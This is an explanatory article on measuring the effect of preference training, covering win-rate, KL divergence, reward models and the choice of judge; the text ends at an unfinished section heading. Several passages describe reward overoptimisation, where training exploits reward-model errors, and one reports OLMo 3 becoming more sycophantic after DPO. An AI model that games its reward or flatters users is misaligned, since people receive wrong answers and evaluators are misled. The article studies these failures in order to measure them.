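# Measuring whether preference training improved a language model: win-rate, KL divergence and preference accuracy

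## The starting model, the reward model and what training optimises

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In preference training, a late stage of building the model, developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better, then adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. To find out whether this helped, they compare the model before and after preference training. They mostly report win-rates, KL divergences and preference accuracies. The meaning of these figures depends on the starting model and the score that training optimised.

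### From demonstrations to a reward model

Pretraining on a very large body of text makes a model good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering requests. Supervised fine-tuning helps with this. People write example responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones.

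The model at the end of this stage is the starting model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for "reference policy". In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that picks actions, and here the actions are responses. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.

The next step is to collect preferences. The starting model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another language model, picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because scores are harder to collect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had labelers for InstructGPT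 rank four to nine responses at once, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). InstructGPT's training used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for the supervised stage, 33,000 prompts with rankings for this stage, and another 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning that followed.

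The pairs train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it from the starting model by swapping the final layer for one with a scalar output. Fitting that number to comparisons requires an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

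The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $r$ is the reward. If two responses have equal rewards, people prefer each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

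This formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change its predictions. A reward of 2.3 can therefore be interpreted only relative to a chosen zero, and papers choose it differently. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the human demonstrations average 0, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift them so that the model's average reward before optimisation is 0.

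The Bradley-Terry assumption is convenient, but it may not fit human judgement well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that the model comes from matches between players, and that it isn't obvious why it succeeds at turning sparse comparisons of responses into reward values. In *Lecture 8* of his post-training course, the researcher Nathan Lambert lists ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind any single score: they drift while people are labelling, shift with framing, and can be circular on complex questions. If a majority prefers the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

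### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The model under training, $\pi$, samples a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, typically PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which restrains how far a single update can move the model), changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The score has a deduction built into it. Ziegler and colleagues, whose pipeline most later work follows, trained on

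$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so that a response costs something if the trained model has made it much more probable than it was at the start. Averaged over the trained model's own responses, the log-ratio is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence of the trained model from the starting model. The whole objective is therefore expected reward minus β times KL:

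$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

with a further average over prompts. The coefficient β is a price: the amount of reward that one unit of divergence must earn to be worth having.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

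With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of the proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r in the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training doesn't affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

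Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by $e^{1/\beta}$. A large β leaves the starting model nearly unchanged, and as β approaches zero the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response. A response that had zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

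Actual training only approaches this optimum, and does so unevenly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. β is therefore a poor guide to how far a model has moved, so researchers have to measure the KL divergence itself.

### Skipping the reward model

Reinforcement learning of this kind is expensive. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PPO needs four models in memory at once: the one under training, the starting model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts the reward to come. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the last two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the formula for the optimum backwards, using the expression for $r$ in the proof above. The awkward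 term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it drops out. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

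The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio, which is called the implicit reward. Training becomes ordinary classification on stored pairs and requires no sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups DPO and its descendants as "direct alignment algorithms", a branch of preference fine-tuning alongside the older approach.

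Preference training is often no longer the last stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the typical recipe for reasoning models as supervised fine-tuning, an optional round of DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Measuring the effect of the preference stage on such a model requires comparing the checkpoints from just before and just after it, because the released model also reflects the later reinforcement learning.

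### Why the supervised model is the baseline

The starting model is used throughout the procedure. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the supervised models supplied the first summaries for comparison, the initial parameters of both the reward model and the trained model, and the baseline for evaluation. The KL penalty is also measured against the supervised model. Comparing the trained model with its starting model holds architecture, size, pretraining and demonstrations fixed, so only the preference training differs.

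Published comparisons do not always measure a trained model against the model it started from. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, with one 175-billion-parameter supervised model, chosen because its performance was near the middle of the models they tested. This puts all their models on one scale, but the smallest model's result then combines the effect of preference training with the effect of its much smaller size. When DPO is run on a public dataset, the model that wrote the responses may be unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues then build a substitute reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so the "before" model is not the one that produced the pairs.

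### Proxy reward and gold reward

Training increases the proxy reward, a score meant to track the quality we want, which is called the gold reward. For a deployed assistant, the gold reward is whatever people would conclude on good reflection, which nobody can measure directly. In experiments, a larger reward model often stands in for it. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then score every response with both the proxy and the gold model.

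Training is almost guaranteed to raise the proxy reward, whatever the reward model has learned. The starting model has zero divergence from itself, so its value on the objective is its mean proxy reward. The optimal policy does at least as well on the objective after subtracting a penalty that is never negative, so its mean proxy reward must be at least as high. This holds even for a reward model that gives scores at random, so a higher proxy reward is evidence only that the optimiser worked.

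Testing on new prompts does not help with this problem, because the proxy reward rises on those too, even though it is the wrong quantity. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of his course, distinguishes this problem from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, under heavy enough optimisation, their reward model's scores ran opposite to what labelers preferred.

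The gap between proxy and gold can persist without a separate reward model because the labels can contain it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model whose DPO data include 125,000 pairs labelled by a rule of thumb, with the response from a 32-billion-parameter model marked as preferred and the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage and remained elevated through the subsequent reinforcement learning.

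### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. A is poor, B is better and C is good, and the reward model scores all three correctly. But it overrates D, which gets the highest proxy reward, 3, even though its gold reward is −1, the lowest of the four. D might be a long, confident answer that is wrong. The last three columns of the table give the optimal policy for three values of β.

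| | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.229 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.331 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.312 | 0.386 | 0.320 |
| D | 3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.128 | 0.262 | 0.592 |
| Mean proxy reward | | | 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.81 | 2.49 |
| Mean gold reward | | | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

For β = 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$, $e^2$ and $e^3$, which gives 0.400, 0.951, 1.478 and 1.004. These add up to $Z = 3.833$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the column. With real responses, the sum has far too many terms to compute, so practitioners estimate KL divergence from samples.

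A reward model can easily make an error like the one on D, because only about one in ten pairs of responses drawn from the starting model includes D, so the comparisons contain little information about it. The reward model predicts that people will choose D over C 73% of the time, but they would choose C 95% of the time if their choices followed the gold rewards. After training against this reward model at β = 0.5, the model gives D in 59% of its answers, although the starting model rarely gave it.

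Mean proxy reward rises with each column to the right, but mean gold reward rises from 0.70 to 0.83, then falls to 0.76 and 0.12. Someone who saw only the proxy row would pick the model with the lowest gold reward of the four. The penalty on divergence slows the fall in gold reward but doesn't prevent it. With β close to zero, the model would answer D every time, for a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of −1. The fall comes from the proxy reward rather than the optimisation, since training on the gold reward at β = 1 would have raised mean gold reward to 1.37.

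Win-rate measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. Preference accuracy measures how often the trained model or its reward model ranks the preferred response in a labelled pair above the other.

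## Win-rate against the starting model

To measure a win-rate, give the same prompt to the model before and after preference training, let a judge compare the two responses, and count how often the trained model's response wins. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, describe this as the typical measure of success for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure of the previous section. As a formula, it is an average over prompts and over pairs of responses:

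$$W(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,v(x, y, y')\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response sampled from the trained model and $y'$ is one sampled from the starting model. The verdict $v$ is 1 if the judge prefers $y$, 0 if it prefers $y'$ and ½ for a tie. If training changed nothing, the win-rate is 50% with any judge that treats both models' responses alike. Changing the prompts or the judge changes what the win-rate measures, so "a 70% win-rate" means little unless both are specified.

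### Hard and soft verdicts

When the judge is a reward model, there are two ways to turn a pair of scores into a verdict. A hard verdict records only which score is higher. *InfAlign* and *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) both use this definition. A soft verdict is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$. If the trained model's response scores 0.1 higher, the hard verdict is 1 and the soft verdict is 0.52. If it scores 3 points higher, the hard verdict is still 1 and the soft verdict rises to 0.95.

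Hard verdicts depend only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing the reward scale doesn't change them. Soft verdicts do change with the scale, and multiplying every reward by 10 moves them close to the hard ones.

A human judge's choice between two responses is a 0 or a 1, but people disagree, so the average over many judges is a probability. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) interpret the preference for one response over another as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it. A win-rate from human judges therefore estimates a soft win-rate, even though each verdict is hard.

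A prompted language model can supply either kind. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the probabilities the judge gave to the tokens representing the two responses, and averaged over both presentation orders because judges can favour a response for its position. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, asked the judge for one of five verdicts, from clear loss to clear win, and reduced these to three scores: 0, ½ and 1.

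### The win-rates of the four-response example

With only four possible responses, the win-rate needs no sampling. Start with how each response fares against a random draw from the starting model, which gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. By proxy reward, A ties with A and loses to everything else, so its standing is half of 0.40, or 0.20. B beats A and ties with B, which gives 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575. C has a standing of 0.85 and D of 0.975. The win-rate is the average standing of the trained model's responses. For β = 1:

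$$0.104 \times 0.20 + 0.248 \times 0.575 + 0.386 \times 0.85 + 0.262 \times 0.975 \approx 0.747$$

D is the worst response by gold reward, so its standing drops to 0.025. The standings of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.90. The same sum then gives a win-rate of 53.5%.

| Judge and verdict | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, hard | 62.6% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| Proxy reward, soft | 58.3% | 66.8% | 78.4% |
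| Gold reward, hard | 54.8% | 53.5% | 35.4% |
| Gold reward, soft | 52.7% | 51.7% | 39.8% |

A team that used its own reward model as the judge would report a win-rate of 89.5% for the model at β = 0.5, even though that model loses almost two in three comparisons by gold reward. If people chose by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to gold rewards, a very large human study would find win-rates close to those in the last row. At β = 1 that win-rate is 51.7%, a gain too small for most evaluations to detect.

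In this example the proxy win-rate climbs steadily as β falls, but the pattern is less regular in trained models. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets labelled by a judge model, then used the same judge to compute win-rates. Ordinary RLHF on the first dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, gave win-rates of 54.6%, 69.4%, 63.9% and 70.5% as β fell from 1 to 0.001 by factors of ten. Standard errors were around one point, so the dip at β = 0.01 is unlikely to be sampling noise in the evaluation. Some variants of the objective ended with win-rates below 50%. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge itself did not help, and Zhang and Ranganath attribute most of the shortfall to the difficulty of the optimisation.

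### Estimating a win-rate from samples

A real model has far too many possible responses for an exact sum, so evaluators estimate the win-rate from sampled responses to prompts not used in training. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) took their prompts from test sets they had not used for training or any other evaluation. Human judges preferred the RLHF model to the starting model in 73% of comparisons for summarization and 64% for helpful dialogue. For a second model, whose reward model was trained on labels from a language model instead of people, the figures were 71% and 63%.

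Both models then answer each prompt, and the sampling settings can change the win-rate substantially. Temperature controls how random the output is. At temperature 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable next token. If each response in the four-response example is a single token, then at temperature 0 the starting model always answers A and the β = 1 model always answers C. The win-rate is then 100% by either reward, whereas sampling at temperature 1 gives 74.7% by the proxy reward and 53.5% by the gold reward. At β = 0.5 and temperature 0, the trained model always answers D, and the gold win-rate is zero.

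Evaluators sometimes lower the sampling temperature to get steadier scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless they want to study the model at that lower temperature. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 each chance rounds to 0 or 1, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average score can also shift.

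If users will get the best of several samples, the evaluation should select responses the same way. Balashankar and colleagues define an inference-time win-rate, in which both models' responses pass through the same selection procedure before the judge compares them. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines a related quantity, the win-rate of the selected response against an ordinary response from a reference model.

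The treatment of ties can change the reported win-rate. If 1,000 comparisons produce 300 wins, 100 losses and 600 ties, the win-rate is 60% when ties count as half a win, 75% when they are dropped, and 30% when only outright wins count. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to rank responses without ties. This failed for harmlessness, because many responses were equally safe and a forced ranking meant little. They instead measured the share of responses that people rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model, 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

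### How large the error is

For $n$ independent comparisons without ties and an observed win-rate $w$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 1,000 comparisons and a win-rate of 55%, the standard error is 1.57 points and the interval is 55% plus or minus about 3 points. Halving that interval takes four times as many comparisons.

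Planning an evaluation requires a stricter calculation, because a real improvement can still produce a disappointing sample. Power is the chance that the evaluation detects a difference of a given size. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to a single win-rate tested against 50%, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

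where δ is the distance from 50%. Telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 comparisons. The 51.7% that people would produce in the example takes about 7,000. Two popular sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-v2.0, have 805 and 750 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, either can reliably detect a departure from 50% of about 5 points and nothing much smaller.

Sampling several responses per prompt reduces the variance that comes from which responses the models happened to give, but not the variance that comes from which prompts are in the set. Suppose the trained model's chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. By Miller's arithmetic, two pairs of responses per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four pairs cut it by half, but no number of pairs can cut it by more than two thirds.

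Those extra pairs are not independent evidence. If one prompt suits the trained model, it will tend to win all four comparisons on it. With 1,000 prompts and four pairs each, under the same even spread, treating the 4,000 verdicts as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 1.5 points. The correct figure is 2.2. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them:

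$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(v_{i,c} - \bar v)\Big)^2}$$

Here $c$ runs over prompts, $i$ over the comparisons for one prompt, and $N$ is the total number of comparisons. If all verdicts on a prompt agree, the formula treats them as one observation. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, also accounts for correlation between verdicts on the same prompt, but does so by resampling whole prompts with all their responses.

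Prompts can also be related, for instance when they share a source text or are translations of one question. Each group of related prompts should then be treated as one cluster. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

Repeated sampling also shows how wins are spread across prompts, which an average win-rate does not. *Compare without Despair* (2024) takes several responses from each model to the same prompt and measures how consistently a rater picks the same model. A win-rate of 60% might mean that the trained model always wins on 60% of prompts, or that it wins 60% of the time on every prompt. Developers could look for what the lost prompts have in common in the first case, but would find nothing in the second.

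A judge that supplies probabilities saves some of this effort, because averaging the probabilities directly, instead of drawing a 0 or 1 from each, removes one source of noise. Miller recommends this for scores based on next-token probabilities, and the advice also applies to soft verdicts if the goal is to measure the soft win-rate.

Developers usually test several trained models against one starting model. If they all answer the same prompts, the standard error of a difference between models should come from prompt-by-prompt differences, because the same prompts tend to be easy or hard for every model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this pairing to any number of models. Making many comparisons also produces some impressive results by luck, and *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons made, including any that the user might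 leave out of the report.

### Win-rate and mean reward

Suppose training improves the responses to 10% of prompts by 10 points of reward each and makes the other 90% worse by 0.1. Mean reward rises by 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, but the win-rate is only about 10%. If training instead made the responses to 10% of prompts worse by 10 points and improved the other 90% by 0.1, the win-rate would be about 90% and mean reward would fall by 0.91.

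Both numbers are correct, and which one is more useful depends on what the gains and losses are. If the small losses are slightly clumsier phrasing and the large gains are corrected drug doses, mean reward is the more sensible measure. If the large gains come from a few responses that exploit an error in the reward model, win-rate is safer, because a response with a very high score can still win only one comparison.

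A response's standing in the four-response example is the chance that it beats a random response from the starting model. Balashankar and colleagues call this its calibrated reward. The win-rate is the mean of the calibrated reward, while mean reward averages the raw reward. The two differ because the calibrated reward cannot exceed 1, however large the raw reward is.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities therefore gives the trained model's mean reward minus the starting model's. This difference in mean reward is a soft win-rate measured in log-odds, so moving from 98% to 99% counts for much more than moving from 50% to 51%.

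Training can maximise either reward or win-rate. Yang and colleagues compare the two objectives, both with a KL penalty, and consider win-rate the closer match to how benchmarks score models. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the two objectives share the same optimum when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the trained model is unconstrained, since putting all probability on the top-scoring response then maximises both. But Munos and colleagues point to situations in which the two objectives diverge even though Bradley-Terry describes the preferences perfectly, and a KL penalty is enough to make the solutions differ.

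### The argument that only win-rate is grounded in preference data

Zhang and Ranganath go further and claim that some form of win-rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify without further assumptions. They start from the contents of such data: prompts, pairs of responses from two sources, and a label for the preferred response in each pair. They define an evaluation as any rule that takes a model, an opponent, a distribution of prompts and the probabilities of preference, and returns a number. They call the rule "grounded" if it satisfies two premises.

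Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, in which there is a single prompt, the model always gives one response and its opponent always gives another. The evaluation must then equal $h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response and $h$ is some strictly increasing function. Without this requirement, a model could score well by giving a response that everyone dislikes.

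Prevalence-consistency requires that if a model behaves like model 1 in 30% of cases and like model 2 in the rest, its score is 0.3 times the score of model 1 plus 0.7 times the score of model 2. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Each response is then weighted by how often the model gives it.

The proposition is that an evaluation satisfies both premises if and only if it has the form

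$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_0}\big[\,h\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the opponent. The proof is short. Any distribution over a list of prompts or responses is a mixture of certainties. Applying prevalence-consistency to the prompts, the model and the opponent in turn breaks the evaluation down into a weighted sum of simplest cases, and preference-consistency fixes the value of each one.

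If $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula is the ordinary win-rate. If $h$ takes log-odds and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, it is mean reward up to a constant. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer win-rate to mean reward, but it does rule out accuracy on a stored set of labelled pairs, because the trained model may rarely produce the responses in those pairs.

The mathematics is sound, so one can object only to the premises or to what they leave open. Prevalence-consistency is the more demanding premise because it requires the evaluation to be an average. A developer who cares about the worst 1% of prompts has good reason to reject it. So does one who values variety among a model's answers to the same prompt, because an average over single responses can't measure that variety. Munos and colleagues train for the best result against the toughest opponent, which is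 also a worst case rather than an average over opponents.

#### The choice of opponent

A win-rate depends on the opponent, which the evaluator has to choose. The starting model is the natural choice for testing whether preference training helped, but win-rates against it can mislead when people use them to rank trained models. In the summarisation experiments of Lee and colleagues, a model whose reward came directly from a language model's ratings beat the starting model 74% of the time. A model trained through a separate reward model, with a labelling model of the same size, beat it 68% of the time. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the first 60% of the time, a clearer result than the six-point gap suggests.

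Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of opponent affects rankings. They used each of 22 models in turn as the common opponent on Arena-Hard-v2.0 and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.96 with a mid-table opponent to 0.82 with the strongest, OpenAI's o3. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts contributed nothing to the ranking. Very weak opponents caused the same problem by losing to every other model on many prompts. A starting model becomes a very weak opponent as training succeeds, so two trained models that both beat it 95% of the time may still differ a good deal from each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against ranking through a common opponent when there are three models or fewer, or when a natural baseline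 exists.

#### Intransitive preferences

Zhang and Ranganath's proof does not assume that preferences are transitive, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation* notes that a pairwise win-rate is well defined without a Bradley-Terry model. This is an advantage over a single score, but it also means that model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Xu and colleagues looked for circular preferences in the verdicts of two language-model judges on AlpacaEval prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8.5% of prompts produced a contradiction among three models, most often when the three were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 20% did. Across whole sets of prompts the contradictions mostly averaged out, and no three models formed a full circle when the judge saw both orders. Even so, when each of 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept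 the same rank throughout. Newer judges may produce fewer contradictions, since both of these date from 2023 and the weaker one did far worse.

Hard win-rates can be circular even when every response has a fixed and correct score, so a better judge would not remove circles altogether. Take three models that each give one of three equally likely responses. The first model's responses score 2, 4 and 9, the second's 1, 6 and 8, and the third's 3, 5 and 7. All three have a mean score of 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings. If a new checkpoint beats last week's, and last week's beat the starting model, the new one may still lose to the starting model, so developers have to compare those two directly.

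#### How much better a response is

An ordinary win-rate counts a narrow win the same as a decisive one, at least when each comparison is scored as simply a win or a loss. Zhang and Ranganath's family includes evaluations that take margins into account through the function $h$, but the premises do not determine which $h$ to use. Whether training counts as a success can depend on that choice.

In the four-response example with β = 0.85, the trained model gives D 32% of the time. Its mean gold reward is 0.68, below the starting model's 0.70, but its gold win-rate is above half, at 51.4% with hard verdicts and 50.3% with soft ones. This happens because D loses by up to 3 points, which lowers the mean reward, while each comparison counts as at most one loss in the win-rate. If people choose according to the gold rewards by the Bradley-Terry formula, the model has improved when $h$ is the plain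 probability and got worse when $h$ is the log-odds. Both evaluations are grounded in Zhang and Ranganath's sense.

#### Whether the judge is right

The preference probabilities are also an input, and the proposition holds for any judge. In the example, the same model at β = 0.5 has a win-rate of 89.5% by proxy reward and 35.4% by gold reward, and both are equally valid.

Replacing the reward model with people doesn't guarantee the right probabilities either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from two kinds of label that only look like them. Non-attitudes arise when the material gives no plausible basis for a preference, as when an annotator rates a routine greeting very differently on different occasions. Constructed preferences arise when several legitimate standards apply and the annotator settles on one in the moment, as when judging a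 neutral answer to a controversial question. The paper proposes checking whether ratings stay the same over time, when items are reworded or reordered, and across items that involve the same value. An evaluator who skips these checks will count non-attitudes as wins or losses.

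## Who judges the comparison

The gold reward is available only in experiments, so evaluators need a substitute judge. A good substitute has different errors from those that training exploited.

The training reward model is the worst judge by this standard, because its mistakes are the ones the optimiser exploited. A high win-rate from it shows only that the optimiser worked. It is still a useful check on the training run, since a win-rate near 50% means that the optimiser failed. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) argue against using the reward model being optimised to evaluate response quality, which some earlier work had done.

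### A second reward model

The cheapest independent judge is another reward model, trained on preferences that were not used to train the first. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained language models against reward models from the first half and scored the responses with reward models from the second. They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs they trained every language model against the largest reward model, and in the other they trained each one against a reward model of its own size.

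In every run, the two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the second reward model giving the lower score. The gap is the part of the apparent gain that depended on peculiarities of the first reward model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in the same way. When one dataset is split between them, both models learn from the same annotators and the same kinds of prompt, and the gap reveals only errors that they do not share. Suppose that, in the four-response example, a second reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D 1.5. That is closer to D's gold reward of −1 than the first model's 3, but still far too high. With this second model as judge, the win-rate at β = 0.5 is 79.3%, against 89.5% with the training reward model.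 A developer might read the ten-point drop as mild overoptimisation, although the gold win-rate is only 35.4%.

The same work describes a reward model error that splitting the data would probably not expose. In one test comparison, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing, and the other gives a polished explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward models strongly preferred the second. The researchers suggest this happened because they had written that response themselves, while the training data contained only responses from language models. Both halves of the data would have lacked human-written responses.

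Pace and colleagues used two judges that were further removed from training. Their method improves a reward model by adding artificial preference pairs to its training data. Each pair consists of the best and worst of 64 sampled responses, as ranked by an existing preference model. To evaluate the results, they trained a separate "autorater" on the test portion of the human preferences, which the reward models had not seen. The autorater compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on 1,000 prompts, with the two responses in random order. GPT-4 also judged the pairs, once in each order, and the researchers averaged its two verdicts. One rival method in the study learns from a language model's preference labels. They used PaLM 2 for those labels so that this method would not be optimised for GPT-4's verdicts.

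On summaries of Reddit posts, the reward model's best-of-64 choices had an autorater win-rate of 85.2% before the artificial pairs and 90.4% after. These are surprisingly high figures for a judge that matched human labels on only 71.3% of pairs outside its training data. If the judge is right with probability $a$ on every pair, and the true win-rate is $w$, the observed win-rate is

$$a\,w + (1-a)(1-w)$$

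which cannot exceed $a$ when $a$ is above one half. With random mistakes at that rate, even a model that won every comparison would score 71.3%. There are two likely explanations for the 90.4%. Best-of-64 summaries may be much easier to tell from ordinary ones than the labelled pairs were, or the autorater may share some of the reward model's mistakes. The second is plausible because both are T5 models, a family from Google, and both learned from the same pool of annotators. A GPT-4 verdict is valuable here because it comes from a different family of models.

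### Ensembles of reward models

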